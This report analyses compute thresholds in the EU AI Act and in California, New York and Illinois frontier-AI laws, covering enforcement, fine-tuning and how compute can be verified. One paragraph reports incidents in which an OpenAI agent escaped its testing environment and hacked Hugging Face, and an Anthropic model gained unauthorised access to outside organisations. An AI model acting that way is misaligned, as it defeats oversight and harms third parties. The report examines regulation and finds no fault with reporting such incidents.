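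Even after an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can designate the model under the criteria in Annex XIII. The duties then start when the provider learns of the designation. If the Commission designates a model because its provider failed to notify, the duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold, and the provider may also have to pay a fine.

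A provider can ask for reassessment of whether a designated model still belongs in the category, but the guidelines describe no similar procedure for a model that entered because of its compute. GPT-4 was among the most advanced models in 2023 and no longer is, but its training compute of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP will always be above the present threshold. Unless the Commission raises that threshold, the provider of such a model has no obvious way to argue that newer models have overtaken it.

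### How far a company can rely on the guidelines

When the guidelines came out, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said they would provide legal certainty and help companies "to innovate with confidence", according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The Commission makes the same claim in its FAQ, but also warns that "a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary". The wording of the guidelines had become more modest during drafting, from the AI Office calling compute "currently the best metric for legal certainty" in April to the Commission calling a criterion based on it "the most suitable approach at present" in July.

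The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A company that disagrees with the 10^23 test may argue from the Act's definition instead, but it risks a dispute with a regulator that has said it will enforce the law according to the guidelines.

Following the guidelines gives a company some protection. The Commission alone enforces these duties, so no national authority can fine a provider on a different reading of them. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, a 2005 case about fines in competition law, the Court also held that the Commission cannot depart from its published guidelines in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. This probably protects a company with a weak chatbot at 10^22 FLOP quite well. A company with a surprisingly capable model at 9 × 10^22 has much less protection,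 because the guidelines allow for exceptions and the Commission could cover the model without departing from them.

The two thresholds also differ in how easily the Commission can change them. The 10^23 figure appears only in the guidelines, which the Commission can amend or withdraw by publishing a new text. The Commission took less than three months to raise it from 10^22. The 10^25 figure is in the Act itself, so the Commission needs a delegated act to change it. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Companies would therefore have at least some warning of a new threshold. The Commission can also use a delegated act to add benchmarks or other indicators, which could require providers to notify it for reasons unrelated to compute.

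Neither figure had changed by the middle of 2026. In May, the official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still carried the July 2025 text, and in July the Act still used the 10^25 figure. EU legislators amended the Act in 2026, chiefly to delay its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in border control. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that this delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

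In 2026 the AI Office published new questions and answers covering the compute threshold and the position of those who modify existing models. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises them and adds that companies had found the underlying distinctions difficult to interpret in practice. These include distinctions based on what a model can do, how far someone has modified it and how a company deploys it. A compute total does not fully settle any of them.

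The Commission expects providers that have not signed its code of practice, a voluntary set of measures for meeting the Act's duties, to report how they comply by other means. Orrick points out that the guidelines give no legal basis for this unless the AI Office has asked for the information. The Commission can use guidelines to interpret duties in the Act but not to create new ones, so providers that have not signed may be unsure whether they are legally required to report. Orrick also found no significant explanation of how the duties apply while a model is still in development, although the AI Office had promised one.

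These criticisms mostly concern what a covered company has to do and when. The Commission's claim holds up fairly well on whether a company is covered in the most common cases: a large language model trained from scratch and a small fine-tune of an existing one. It holds up much less well for specialised models, capable models trained with just under 10^23 FLOP, and companies that modify a model but cannot find out how the original developer trained it.

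### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August 2026, a provider that misjudged whether it was covered could not be fined, although the duties already applied. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models and order corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which could be more than a small developer earns in a year.

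The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's first choice. The AI Office reserves its formal powers, including fines, for cases where these dialogues are not enough. A company unsure whether it is covered therefore has a chance to ask before it commits itself, although an informal answer from the AI Office, like the guidelines, would not bind the courts.

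The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office expects providers to have already checked whether they meet the criteria for general-purpose models and for systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their heavier duties, so a company could use the questions it received to learn something about how the AI Office had classified it.

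The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Epoch AI had found only 12 developers with publicly disclosed models above 10^25 in mid-2025, so the AI Office was probably also questioning companies that only the 10^23 test would cover. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The requests did not establish whether any particular model was in scope.

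The AI Office may not have enough staff to examine many doubtful cases closely. Lawfare cites a report by Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A regulator short of staff has good reason to rely on the 10^23 threshold and consider exceptions on either side of it only when someone brings a case to its attention. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can bring a case by lodging a complaint against the model's provider.

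A company that wrongly decides it is not covered could remain at risk of a fine for years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules that would normally give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The company would need to keep the records behind its compute estimate for at least as long, since it might have no other way by then to show that its judgement was reasonable.

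The first public argument about the scope of these rules was over safety incidents. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In another, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the AI Office sent both companies requests for information and that legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked both companies for more details, including where the incidents had affected the EU.

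Training compute is unlikely to settle that argument, because both developers have had models above 10^25 FLOP for years. Orrick found no explanation of how the duties apply before a model reaches the market. That omission could matter more than training compute if a model causes harm while its developer is still testing it.

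## September 2025 to mid-2026: American state laws and who may interpret them

In less than a year, three American states adopted nearly the same definition of a frontier developer. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026. All three laws set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, and each has a single sentence on what counts toward it. A company unsure whether it is covered therefore depends heavily on the official who has the power to interpret that sentence, and the states differ a good deal in who that is.

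### One definition in three states

The table gives the main terms of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *S. 8828* (which replaced the original text of the RAISE Act), and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | More than $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Same | Same |
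| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Usual deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

A company that read the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it would have found a different test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the law applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. The Reason Foundation noted that it also covered some smaller models that cost at least $5 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that Hochul wrote in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate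 specificity", and that she had already agreed on changes with the legislature. For about three months, therefore, the law contained a test that both she and the legislature expected to replace. Loring's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) warned readers of this and described the agreed version instead.

New York's March 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act changed which developers have the heavier duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that a revenue test identical to California's replaced the earlier test for large developers. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that had spent $150 million training a model above 10^26 operations would probably have had all the duties under the first version, and now has only the lighter ones. A company with $2 billion in revenue that had trained such a model for $90 million would not have been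 covered by the first version, and now has all the duties.

Revenue is easier to check than the cost of computing power. The test uses a company's gross revenue, whether from AI or anything else, and the figure is fixed once the year ends. It includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its parent. A laboratory with no sales can therefore be a large frontier developer if its parent has enough revenue. An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer, and none of the three laws defines "control".

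The revenue threshold also largely determines the penalty for a mistake about compute. The penalty sections in California's law, New York's law and the version of the Illinois bill that passed its first chamber apply only to large frontier developers. Suppose a company with $400 million in revenue wrongly estimates that its model used 9 × 10^25 operations and releases it without a transparency report. The company has broken the law, but the attorney general cannot seek a penalty under these sections. A company with $600 million in revenue could face a penalty of up to $1 million for the same mistake, and in New York up to $3 million for each later violation.

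New York and Illinois will also force large companies to take a position on whether they are covered. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement. New York's penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, and the engrossed version of the Illinois bill had the same figure. A company in doubt could file as a precaution, but it would then have to pay a share of the regulator's costs and appear on a public list of large frontier developers.

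The laws differ slightly on when a company becomes a frontier developer. In California and New York, a company qualifies when it begins a training run that it "intends" to take past 10^26 operations. The Illinois definition doesn't mention intention and covers anyone who "initiates the training of" a frontier model. A company that starts a run in March and passes 10^26 in June could argue that, under Illinois law, no frontier model existed until June. This probably matters little, because the transparency report is due only when the company releases the model. If the company abandons the run at 6 × 10^25, it should also stop meeting California's definition, because it hasn't used enough compute and no longer intends to.

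New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. These limits hardly matter for commercial developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers offer their most advanced models nationwide. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion.

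### Fine-tuning someone else's model

The shared definition is least clear for a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Curl tentatively reads SB 53 as counting the original developer's compute toward the company's total.

Airbnb, Curl's example, uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. If it fine-tuned a version with 200 billion active parameters on a billion tokens of customer-service conversations, this would take 1.2 × 10^21 operations by the usual formula, about one eighty-thousandth of the threshold. On the cumulative reading, Airbnb would then have a frontier model if Alibaba had used 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train the original, but not if it had used 9 × 10^25. Airbnb's fine-tuning makes no practical difference to the result, which depends on a figure that Alibaba has not disclosed.

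Airbnb's revenue is far above $500 million, so on this reading, adapting a chatbot to answer questions about bookings could make it a large frontier developer. It would then have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that gives expert help with biological weapons, and send the state regular summaries of any assessments it made of risks from its internal use of the model.

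SB 53 can also be read more narrowly. Its definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used in both the original training and later modifications. But someone who trains such a model is a frontier developer only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Airbnb has used 1.2 × 10^21 operations, which is below the threshold. Its version of Qwen could therefore be a frontier model without making Airbnb a frontier developer, and Airbnb could use its own records to show that it is not one. Curl does not discuss the quoted clause.

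The narrower reading seems better. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies "behind the frontier", and SB 53's review section describes the intended targets as developers who are "themselves at the frontier". Airbnb is not small, but it is not at the frontier of AI development. Under this reading, the cumulative count would still stop a developer from avoiding the law by splitting a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations into an original run of 8 × 10^25 and "fine-tuning" of 7 × 10^25.

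An enforcer could reply that the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to serve its purposes, which may help the argument for wider coverage. The question is open, although it is a strained reading to say that Airbnb "used" computing power that Alibaba consumed before Airbnb was involved.

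New York has the same wording as California. Illinois defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and does not refer separately to the computing power that person has used. A company that fine-tunes a model could still argue in Illinois that only its own computing power matters, but the argument is weaker there. The three laws could therefore treat Airbnb differently, although lawyers describe them as harmonised.

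The narrower reading leaves a gap, however. Curl worries that without a cumulative count, companies that build products on AI models, such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI, could deploy models close to the frontier with limited oversight by fine-tuning open-weight models instead of training their own. The original developer may still have duties for the base model, but its transparency report would not describe another company's later changes.

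Two companies could also divide the training. If one trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and the other continues with 4 × 10^25, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, but neither has used more than 10^26. In New York and Illinois, the definition of "person" includes a group "acting in concert", which would probably cover companies that planned this together. SB 53's own list of definitions does not include "person", and the law counts affiliates only towards revenue.

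#### What a company can work out about a base model

When an open-weight model is small, undisclosed compute is less of an obstacle than Curl suggests. Anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters, even if the developer has not said how much data it used. Dividing 10^26 by six times the number of active parameters gives the number of training tokens needed to reach the threshold.

Pre-training a model with 30 billion active parameters would take about 560 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. That is nearly twice the 300 trillion that Caputo cites as an estimate of the world's stock of text, so a company can be almost certain that the pre-training of such a model stayed below the threshold. With 300 billion active parameters, the figure falls to about 56 trillion tokens, which a well-funded developer might plausibly have used. The calculation also leaves out reinforcement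 learning, which can use a lot of compute without more text. Whether a model crossed the threshold is therefore in serious doubt mainly for the largest open-weight models and for those with a great deal of training after the main run.

A company that wants to avoid the question could choose a smaller base model. It could also ask the original developer to confirm in writing that the total is below 10^26, though a developer with no commercial interest in helping might not do so.

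#### Curl's middle way

Curl proposes counting all the compute that went into a model but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This definition would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. It would avoid the most implausible results of the cumulative reading and still cover companies whose main business is developing AI.

The proposal would also replace part of a numerical test with a standard. A car maker might train its own driving software and separately fine-tune Qwen for its help desk. It would employ many AI engineers, but none of them would work on the help-desk model. A court or regulator would have to weigh those facts to decide whether the company has a "substantial AI development business." Cursor is also a doubtful case, because it could be described as either an AI developer or a software company that uses AI. Curl acknowledges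 that the proposal has ambiguities, but they affect some of the companies whose status it was meant to settle.

The middle way also does not help when compute is undisclosed, because a company that clearly has an AI development business would still not know whether its fine-tuned model was above 10^26 operations.

The European Commission's one-third rule for downstream modifiers would be easier to apply. If California adopted it, Airbnb would not need Alibaba's figure, because a third of the compute for any base model above 10^26 is more than 3.3 × 10^25, over 25,000 times what Airbnb used in the example. But the rule would be clearer largely because it would exclude most companies that build products on open-weight models, which is the gap that worries Curl.

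### What California's review must weigh

The Legislature expected the definitions to need revision. Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code, which SB 53 added, requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and advise the Legislature on any changes. The first report is due by 1 January 2027.

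Three of the review's criteria concern clarity: whether a person can tell, before training or deploying a model, if the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department must also consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align its recommendation with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

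The clarity criteria are useful for comparing the two readings for companies that fine-tune. On the narrower reading, Airbnb can tell from its own training plan, before it starts, whether it is covered. On the cumulative reading, it may never be able to tell, and an outsider would be no more able to. Curl's middle way is clearer than the cumulative reading for companies that plainly do no AI development, but it is less simple than a rule about a company's own compute. However, the criteria apply only to the department's recommendations, and a court interpreting the present definition does not have to follow them.

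For a company that trains its own model from scratch, the current definition does well on the first two criteria but worse on the third, because outsiders can usually only estimate a company's compute. A revenue test can also be hard to verify, since a private company does not have to publish its accounts.

The review section may also give the department conflicting goals. The department must keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier", which is a relative standard. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 was already 4.6 times the threshold in early 2025, so a model at 1.1 × 10^26 is now some way behind the leaders. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicts that more developers will cross a fixed threshold as computing improves, and presents the annual review as the answer to this "scope creep". But companies would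 find it harder to plan around a threshold that rose every year.

The California Department of Technology asked for comments in the first half of 2026, using an online form with a section for each of the three definitions. It held information sessions and reviewed only comments that arrived before 1 June. It warned that it might publish every response with the sender's name, and told people not to include confidential information. This made it hard for a company that found the fine-tuning rule unclear to describe the unreleased model that raised the question.

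California's register of reports owed by agencies, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in August 2026. The department's parent agency, the Government Operations Agency, published a report bearing on the threshold that November. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from the same month, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues wrote that choosing which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

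The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Legislature would have to adopt any recommended update. SB 53 took months to negotiate and took effect about three months after the governor signed it. If a bill based on the first report followed the same calendar, a new definition would apply from January 2028, so companies would have advance notice.

If California adopted a new definition, the three states' definitions would also no longer match, because New York and Illinois would keep theirs until their legislatures changed them. For a time, a company might have to apply different thresholds in California and New York. New York's first report with recommended updates is due on 1 January 2028, and Illinois's is due a year later.

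### Who can settle a doubtful case

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, and so change which companies were covered. The legislature removed this power to address opponents' concerns and substituted the department's annual report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The same round of amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

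Because the power was removed, the attorney general can no longer widen the law without a vote, so a developer below 10^26 operations is less likely to be covered unexpectedly. But the attorney general can also no longer quickly exclude companies like Airbnb. Curl mistakenly writes that the Department of Technology "can update this definition". Under the final text, the department can only recommend that the Legislature change it.

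Three California bodies have a role in the law, but none has an express power to issue binding rules on its scope. The department makes recommendations, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and the attorney general can sue for penalties. The Office may adopt regulations, but only to recognise federal incident-reporting rules at least as strict as California's.

New York gave its regulator much more discretion. The RAISE Act office in the Department of Financial Services, which mainly oversees banks and insurers, may adopt regulations to implement the law "as needed". It could probably specify how to count the compute in a fine-tuned model, what records a company should keep, and what estimate is good enough when a base model's total is unknown. It could not replace 10^26 with another number, because a regulation cannot contradict the statute. The office may also consider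 additional reporting requirements, so clearer rules could come with new duties for companies.

The office's rulemaking power appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the duty to file a disclosure statement. New regulations normally have to go through public comment first, so companies will probably have to decide whether to file before the office has adopted any rule on who must.

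Illinois's approach is closer to California's. Its engrossed bill granted no general rulemaking power, although the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which runs the scheme, may decide the form and content of disclosure statements. An earlier proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), would have required the state's technology department to review the definitions, as in California. The final law instead requires the emergency agency to include any recommended updates in its annual report from 2029.

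The disclosure forms in New York and Illinois may provide useful guidance. They would be weaker guidance than a regulation, but companies would have them sooner. If companies must report their model's training compute "including any base model", the regulator is probably using the cumulative reading. If they must report only the compute they used themselves, Airbnb is less likely to be covered.

California's attorney general can also reduce doubt by writing formal legal opinions for legislators and other public officials, but not for private companies. Courts give these opinions weight but may disagree with them. A company worried about fine-tuning could ask a state legislator to request one. The company would get a reasoned answer about the law, but probably not about its own model, and the answer might not come before it had to start training.

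An enforcement statement could be faster. Curl suggests that the attorney general reduce uncertainty about a different California law, on sexual deepfakes, by explaining when the office would prosecute. The attorney general could do the same for SB 53, for example by announcing that the office will not pursue a company that used less than 10^25 operations of its own on a model someone else trained. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties, so this would remove most of Airbnb's risk. But it would leave the statute unchanged, and a later attorney general could withdraw the statement.

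Curl also argues that courts are likely to give more weight to guidance from the agency in charge of a law. That gives New York an advantage, because its legislature gave one office the task of implementing the RAISE Act. In California, it is unclear which body's interpretation of "frontier developer" would get that weight.

Only a court can give a final answer, and cases may be slow to arrive. Curl expects years of uncertainty and conflicting rulings if the definitions are left to litigation. Only the attorney general can sue to enforce most of SB 53's duties, and an attorney general with limited staff is unlikely to start with a travel company's chatbot. A company could ask a court to declare that the law does not apply to it, but courts generally require a real dispute before they will rule.

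The first ruling on fine-tuning might instead come from an employee's lawsuit. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation when they report certain dangers or violations, and it lets courts award attorney's fees to employees who win. These protections apply at every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. If a company that fine-tunes open-weight models dismissed such an employee for making a report, the employee would have to show that the company was a frontier developer. The court would then have to decide whether the compute used to train the original model counts toward the company's total. An enforcement statement from the attorney general would not prevent that lawsuit.

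## 2025 and 2026: who measures compute and who can check the figure

Developers measure their own training compute under the AI Act and SB 53, and will do so under the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January 2027. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed EU and US compute rules and Britain's voluntary scheme, and found that all relied on developers' own figures and none had an independent technical way to confirm them.

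A company that only wants to know whether the law covers it can usually estimate its total compute to within the 30 per cent margin of error that the European Commission allows, because it can look up how many chips it used, how long they ran and how busy they were. Proving the total to someone else is harder, because a regulator or customer cannot see those records and has to trust the company or find another source.

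A company that fine-tunes another developer's model, as in the example of Airbnb and Alibaba's Qwen, may need such proof from that developer just to learn whether it is covered.

### Why the figure is secret

Many leading developers do not publish their training compute. The usual figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, comes from Epoch AI, not OpenAI. According to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's description of its methods, the figure relies on secondhand reports that allow a rough guess at the chips used and the length of the training run.

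Developers have a commercial reason to keep compute totals secret, because a total reveals other details of a model. Anyone who knows any two of a dense model's compute, parameter count and number of training tokens can calculate the third with the usual formula. If the developer of an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters disclosed a total of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, a rival could calculate that it was trained on about 17 trillion tokens. On Clark's assumptions, excluding the allowance for mishaps, the rival could also estimate the training cost at about $28 million.

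Disclosing only which side of a threshold a model is on reveals much less than disclosing its exact compute. If Alibaba stated that training Qwen took fewer than 10^26 operations, that would probably be enough for Airbnb, and a rival would learn almost nothing about Alibaba's data or budget. Some of this information will become public anyway. Article 52 of the AI Act calls for a published list of models with systemic risk, and New York's public list of large frontier developers will show which companies have passed 10^26, though not with which models.

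### What regulators may ask to see

The European Commission has the widest powers. A provider that notifies it of a model above 10^25 must include the compute estimate and the method behind it. For other general-purpose models, providers should include the figure in their technical documentation, which covers computing resources and energy consumption. The European Commission explains that providers hand over this documentation only when the AI Office asks. In the transparency chapter of the code of practice, the European Commission (2025) says such requests will cover only what is "strictly necessary" for the AI Office's tasks at the time.

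Developers of free and open-source models may be exempt from keeping this documentation, but not if the model has systemic risk. For an open model just under 10^25, the exemption therefore depends on the compute figure that the documentation would help to check.

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition, also lets the Commission request any additional information it needs to assess compliance, plausibly including chip logs, cloud invoices and the provider's calculations. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider that understates its compute in reply to a request could therefore face a fine for the answer as well as for failing to notify.

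If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself under Article 92, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may demand access to source code, the model's parameters and the infrastructure that hosts it, and this access may match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. It may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

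These powers are of limited use for checking compute. An expert with access to a model's parameters can count them exactly, but cannot tell from them how many tokens the developer used in training. The computers that host the model may also not be the ones that trained it. The Commission would probably learn more by requesting the training logs.

The American states ask for much less. SB 53 does not require a developer to report its training compute, so California's attorney general would probably have to obtain the figure through an investigation or a lawsuit. New York's disclosure statement lists a company's identity, contact details and ownership, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A company that files one tells the state that it is a large frontier developer, but does not have to show how it calculated its training compute. New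 York's incident reports don't provide this information either, since the required contents listed by Morrison Foerster are about the incident itself. The state's Department of Financial Services could ask for more, because it has what Davis Wright Tremaine call "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority".

Illinois is the only one of the three to require yearly independent audits. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, from January 2028 a large frontier developer must give its auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The developer must then publish a summary, and the state's emergency agency and attorney general can ask for the full report, according to Crowell & Moring. A developer that fails to comply faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Latham & Watkins reports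 in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

But the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework, and only companies that already accept that they are large frontier developers will hire one. A company that wrongly puts its total at 9 × 10^25 has no reason to commission an audit, so the Illinois system is unlikely to uncover the mistake.

### Estimates from public information

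Outsiders can estimate compute without the developer's help, and Epoch AI does this for hundreds of models. It uses the developer's figure where there is one. Otherwise it prefers to count operations from the model's design and data, because calculating from chip time usually requires guessing the utilisation.

One of its worked examples shows how many guesses an estimate can involve. OpenAI reported that it trained iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia V100s. It did not publish the number format, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit, which gives a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. Epoch AI also assumed 30 per cent utilisation. These assumptions give an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Assuming 50 per cent utilisation would have given 1.35 × 10^22.

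When a developer publishes almost nothing, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its test scores. For each test, it takes models whose compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve that relates compute to score. It uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce the developer's score, then combines the results from many tests. A developer with better training techniques gets a higher score from the same compute, so this method overestimates its compute. Epoch AI reduces this error by comparing models of similar efficiency.

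Epoch AI gives each model one of three confidence labels, each with a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The table shows how far an estimate must be from the European threshold for its whole range to fall on one side.

| Label | Range around the estimate | Clearly above 10^25 | Clearly below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 either way | Over 3 × 10^25 | Under 3.3 × 10^24 |
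| Likely | A factor of 10 | Over 10^26 | Under 10^24 |
| Speculative | A factor of 31 | Over 3.1 × 10^26 | Under 3.2 × 10^23 |

GPT-4 is one of Epoch AI's examples of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, its range runs from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes both the European and the American thresholds. The range may overstate the doubt in some cases, because a label reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameters and data. Epoch AI's average error of 2.2 on models with known totals was also much smaller, although an average error is always smaller than a range that must hold nine times out of ten.

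Epoch AI's main figure also leaves out fine-tuning compute, which it records separately, so even an estimate that followed its rules perfectly could be lower than the legal total.

An estimate this uncertain cannot prove that a company broke the law, but it can give a regulator good reason to ask questions. The European Commission can then formally request the real figure.

### Records held by cloud companies

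When a developer rents chips, the cloud company already logs the type of chip, the hours used, the network layout and the power drawn, mostly for billing and maintenance. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now. Heim and Koessler say one advantage of compute thresholds is that a cloud company can verify how much compute a customer used without learning the customer's trade secrets.

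The chip-hours in these records should be very accurate because customers pay by the chip-hour, but the operation counts are not. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 H100s for 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at their full 16-bit speed throughout, they would perform 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP. At the 20 to 60 per cent utilisation that Erben and colleagues consider normal, they would perform between 1.7 and 5.1 × 10^25. The invoice alone therefore shows that a 16-bit training run of this size was probably above the European threshold and certainly below the American one.

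But the invoice does not show that the customer was training a single model. Ansari cites research in which software recognised AI training from signals such as power and network use, with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model in cooperative conditions. Detecting training is also easier than identifying which model the training belongs to.

Cloud records are better at showing that a company is below a threshold. At its full 8-bit speed of about 2,000 trillion FLOP per second, an H100 needs about 14,000 hours to reach 10^23 FLOP, 1.4 million hours to reach 10^25 and 14 million to reach 10^26. A company that has rented fewer total hours than a threshold requires, and has no other chips, cannot have crossed that threshold with its own training, however efficient it was. At Clark's price of $2 an hour, those hours would cost about $28,000, $2.8 million and $28 million. The calculation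 leaves out work done by others, such as the original training of a base model.

Ansari also describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. The cloud companies would not have to look at the customer's data or code. The warning could also remind a customer that trains in many separate runs to check its own total.

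The main drawback is that one provider's records cover only that provider's chips. A regulator would have to add up records from several providers, and would have none for chips the developer owns. Google, for example, trains its models in its own data centres on chips it designs, so no outside company has billing records for that training.

Electricity use is a rougher measure that also works for privately owned data centres. By Epoch AI's formula, an H100 in a large cluster draws at most about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. At that power and the speed Clark assumed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 48 gigawatt-hours. Meter readings can show that a site is large enough for such a run, but Ansari points out that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation. No published study has measured how often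 the method would raise a false alarm.

### Audits of a company's own logs

An auditor inside the company could see what cloud records leave out. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a system for this kind of auditing, though for a different purpose. They want AI companies to slow down by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable, and outsiders would need a way to confirm that a company had done so. A week earlier, Lifland (2026) had argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any plan for slowing AI development depends on this kind of accounting, because a limit means little if nobody knows how a company uses the rest of its compute.

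Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a company would record every job run on its chips, including the chip type, the hours used, who started the job and, for research, the code and data involved. Staff and AI tools would then sort the jobs into those that improve the company's models and those that do not, such as serving customers. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and publish each category's share of the total, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check the result, and the published report would include an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

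Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would be under strong pressure to report favourable numbers. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even under such pressure, but they do not base that figure on a trial audit. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

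The 6 per cent figure also would not apply directly to a compute threshold, because Dean and Larsen measure how a company divides its chip-hours, while a threshold applies to the operations used to train one model. If a company performs 10^27 operations in a year, 6 per cent of its compute is 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the European threshold. An audit could therefore describe the company's overall compute use quite accurately without showing whether a particular model is covered.

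An auditor could probably also use the same logs to measure the compute behind a single model. Each research entry would link to the other jobs it started, so the auditor could trace the work behind the model, convert chip-hours into operations and add them up. The auditor would also have to sort the jobs by legal category. For example, Dean and Larsen treat all experiments that improve algorithms as capabilities research, but the European Commission (2025) does not count experiments that help only by teaching the researchers something.

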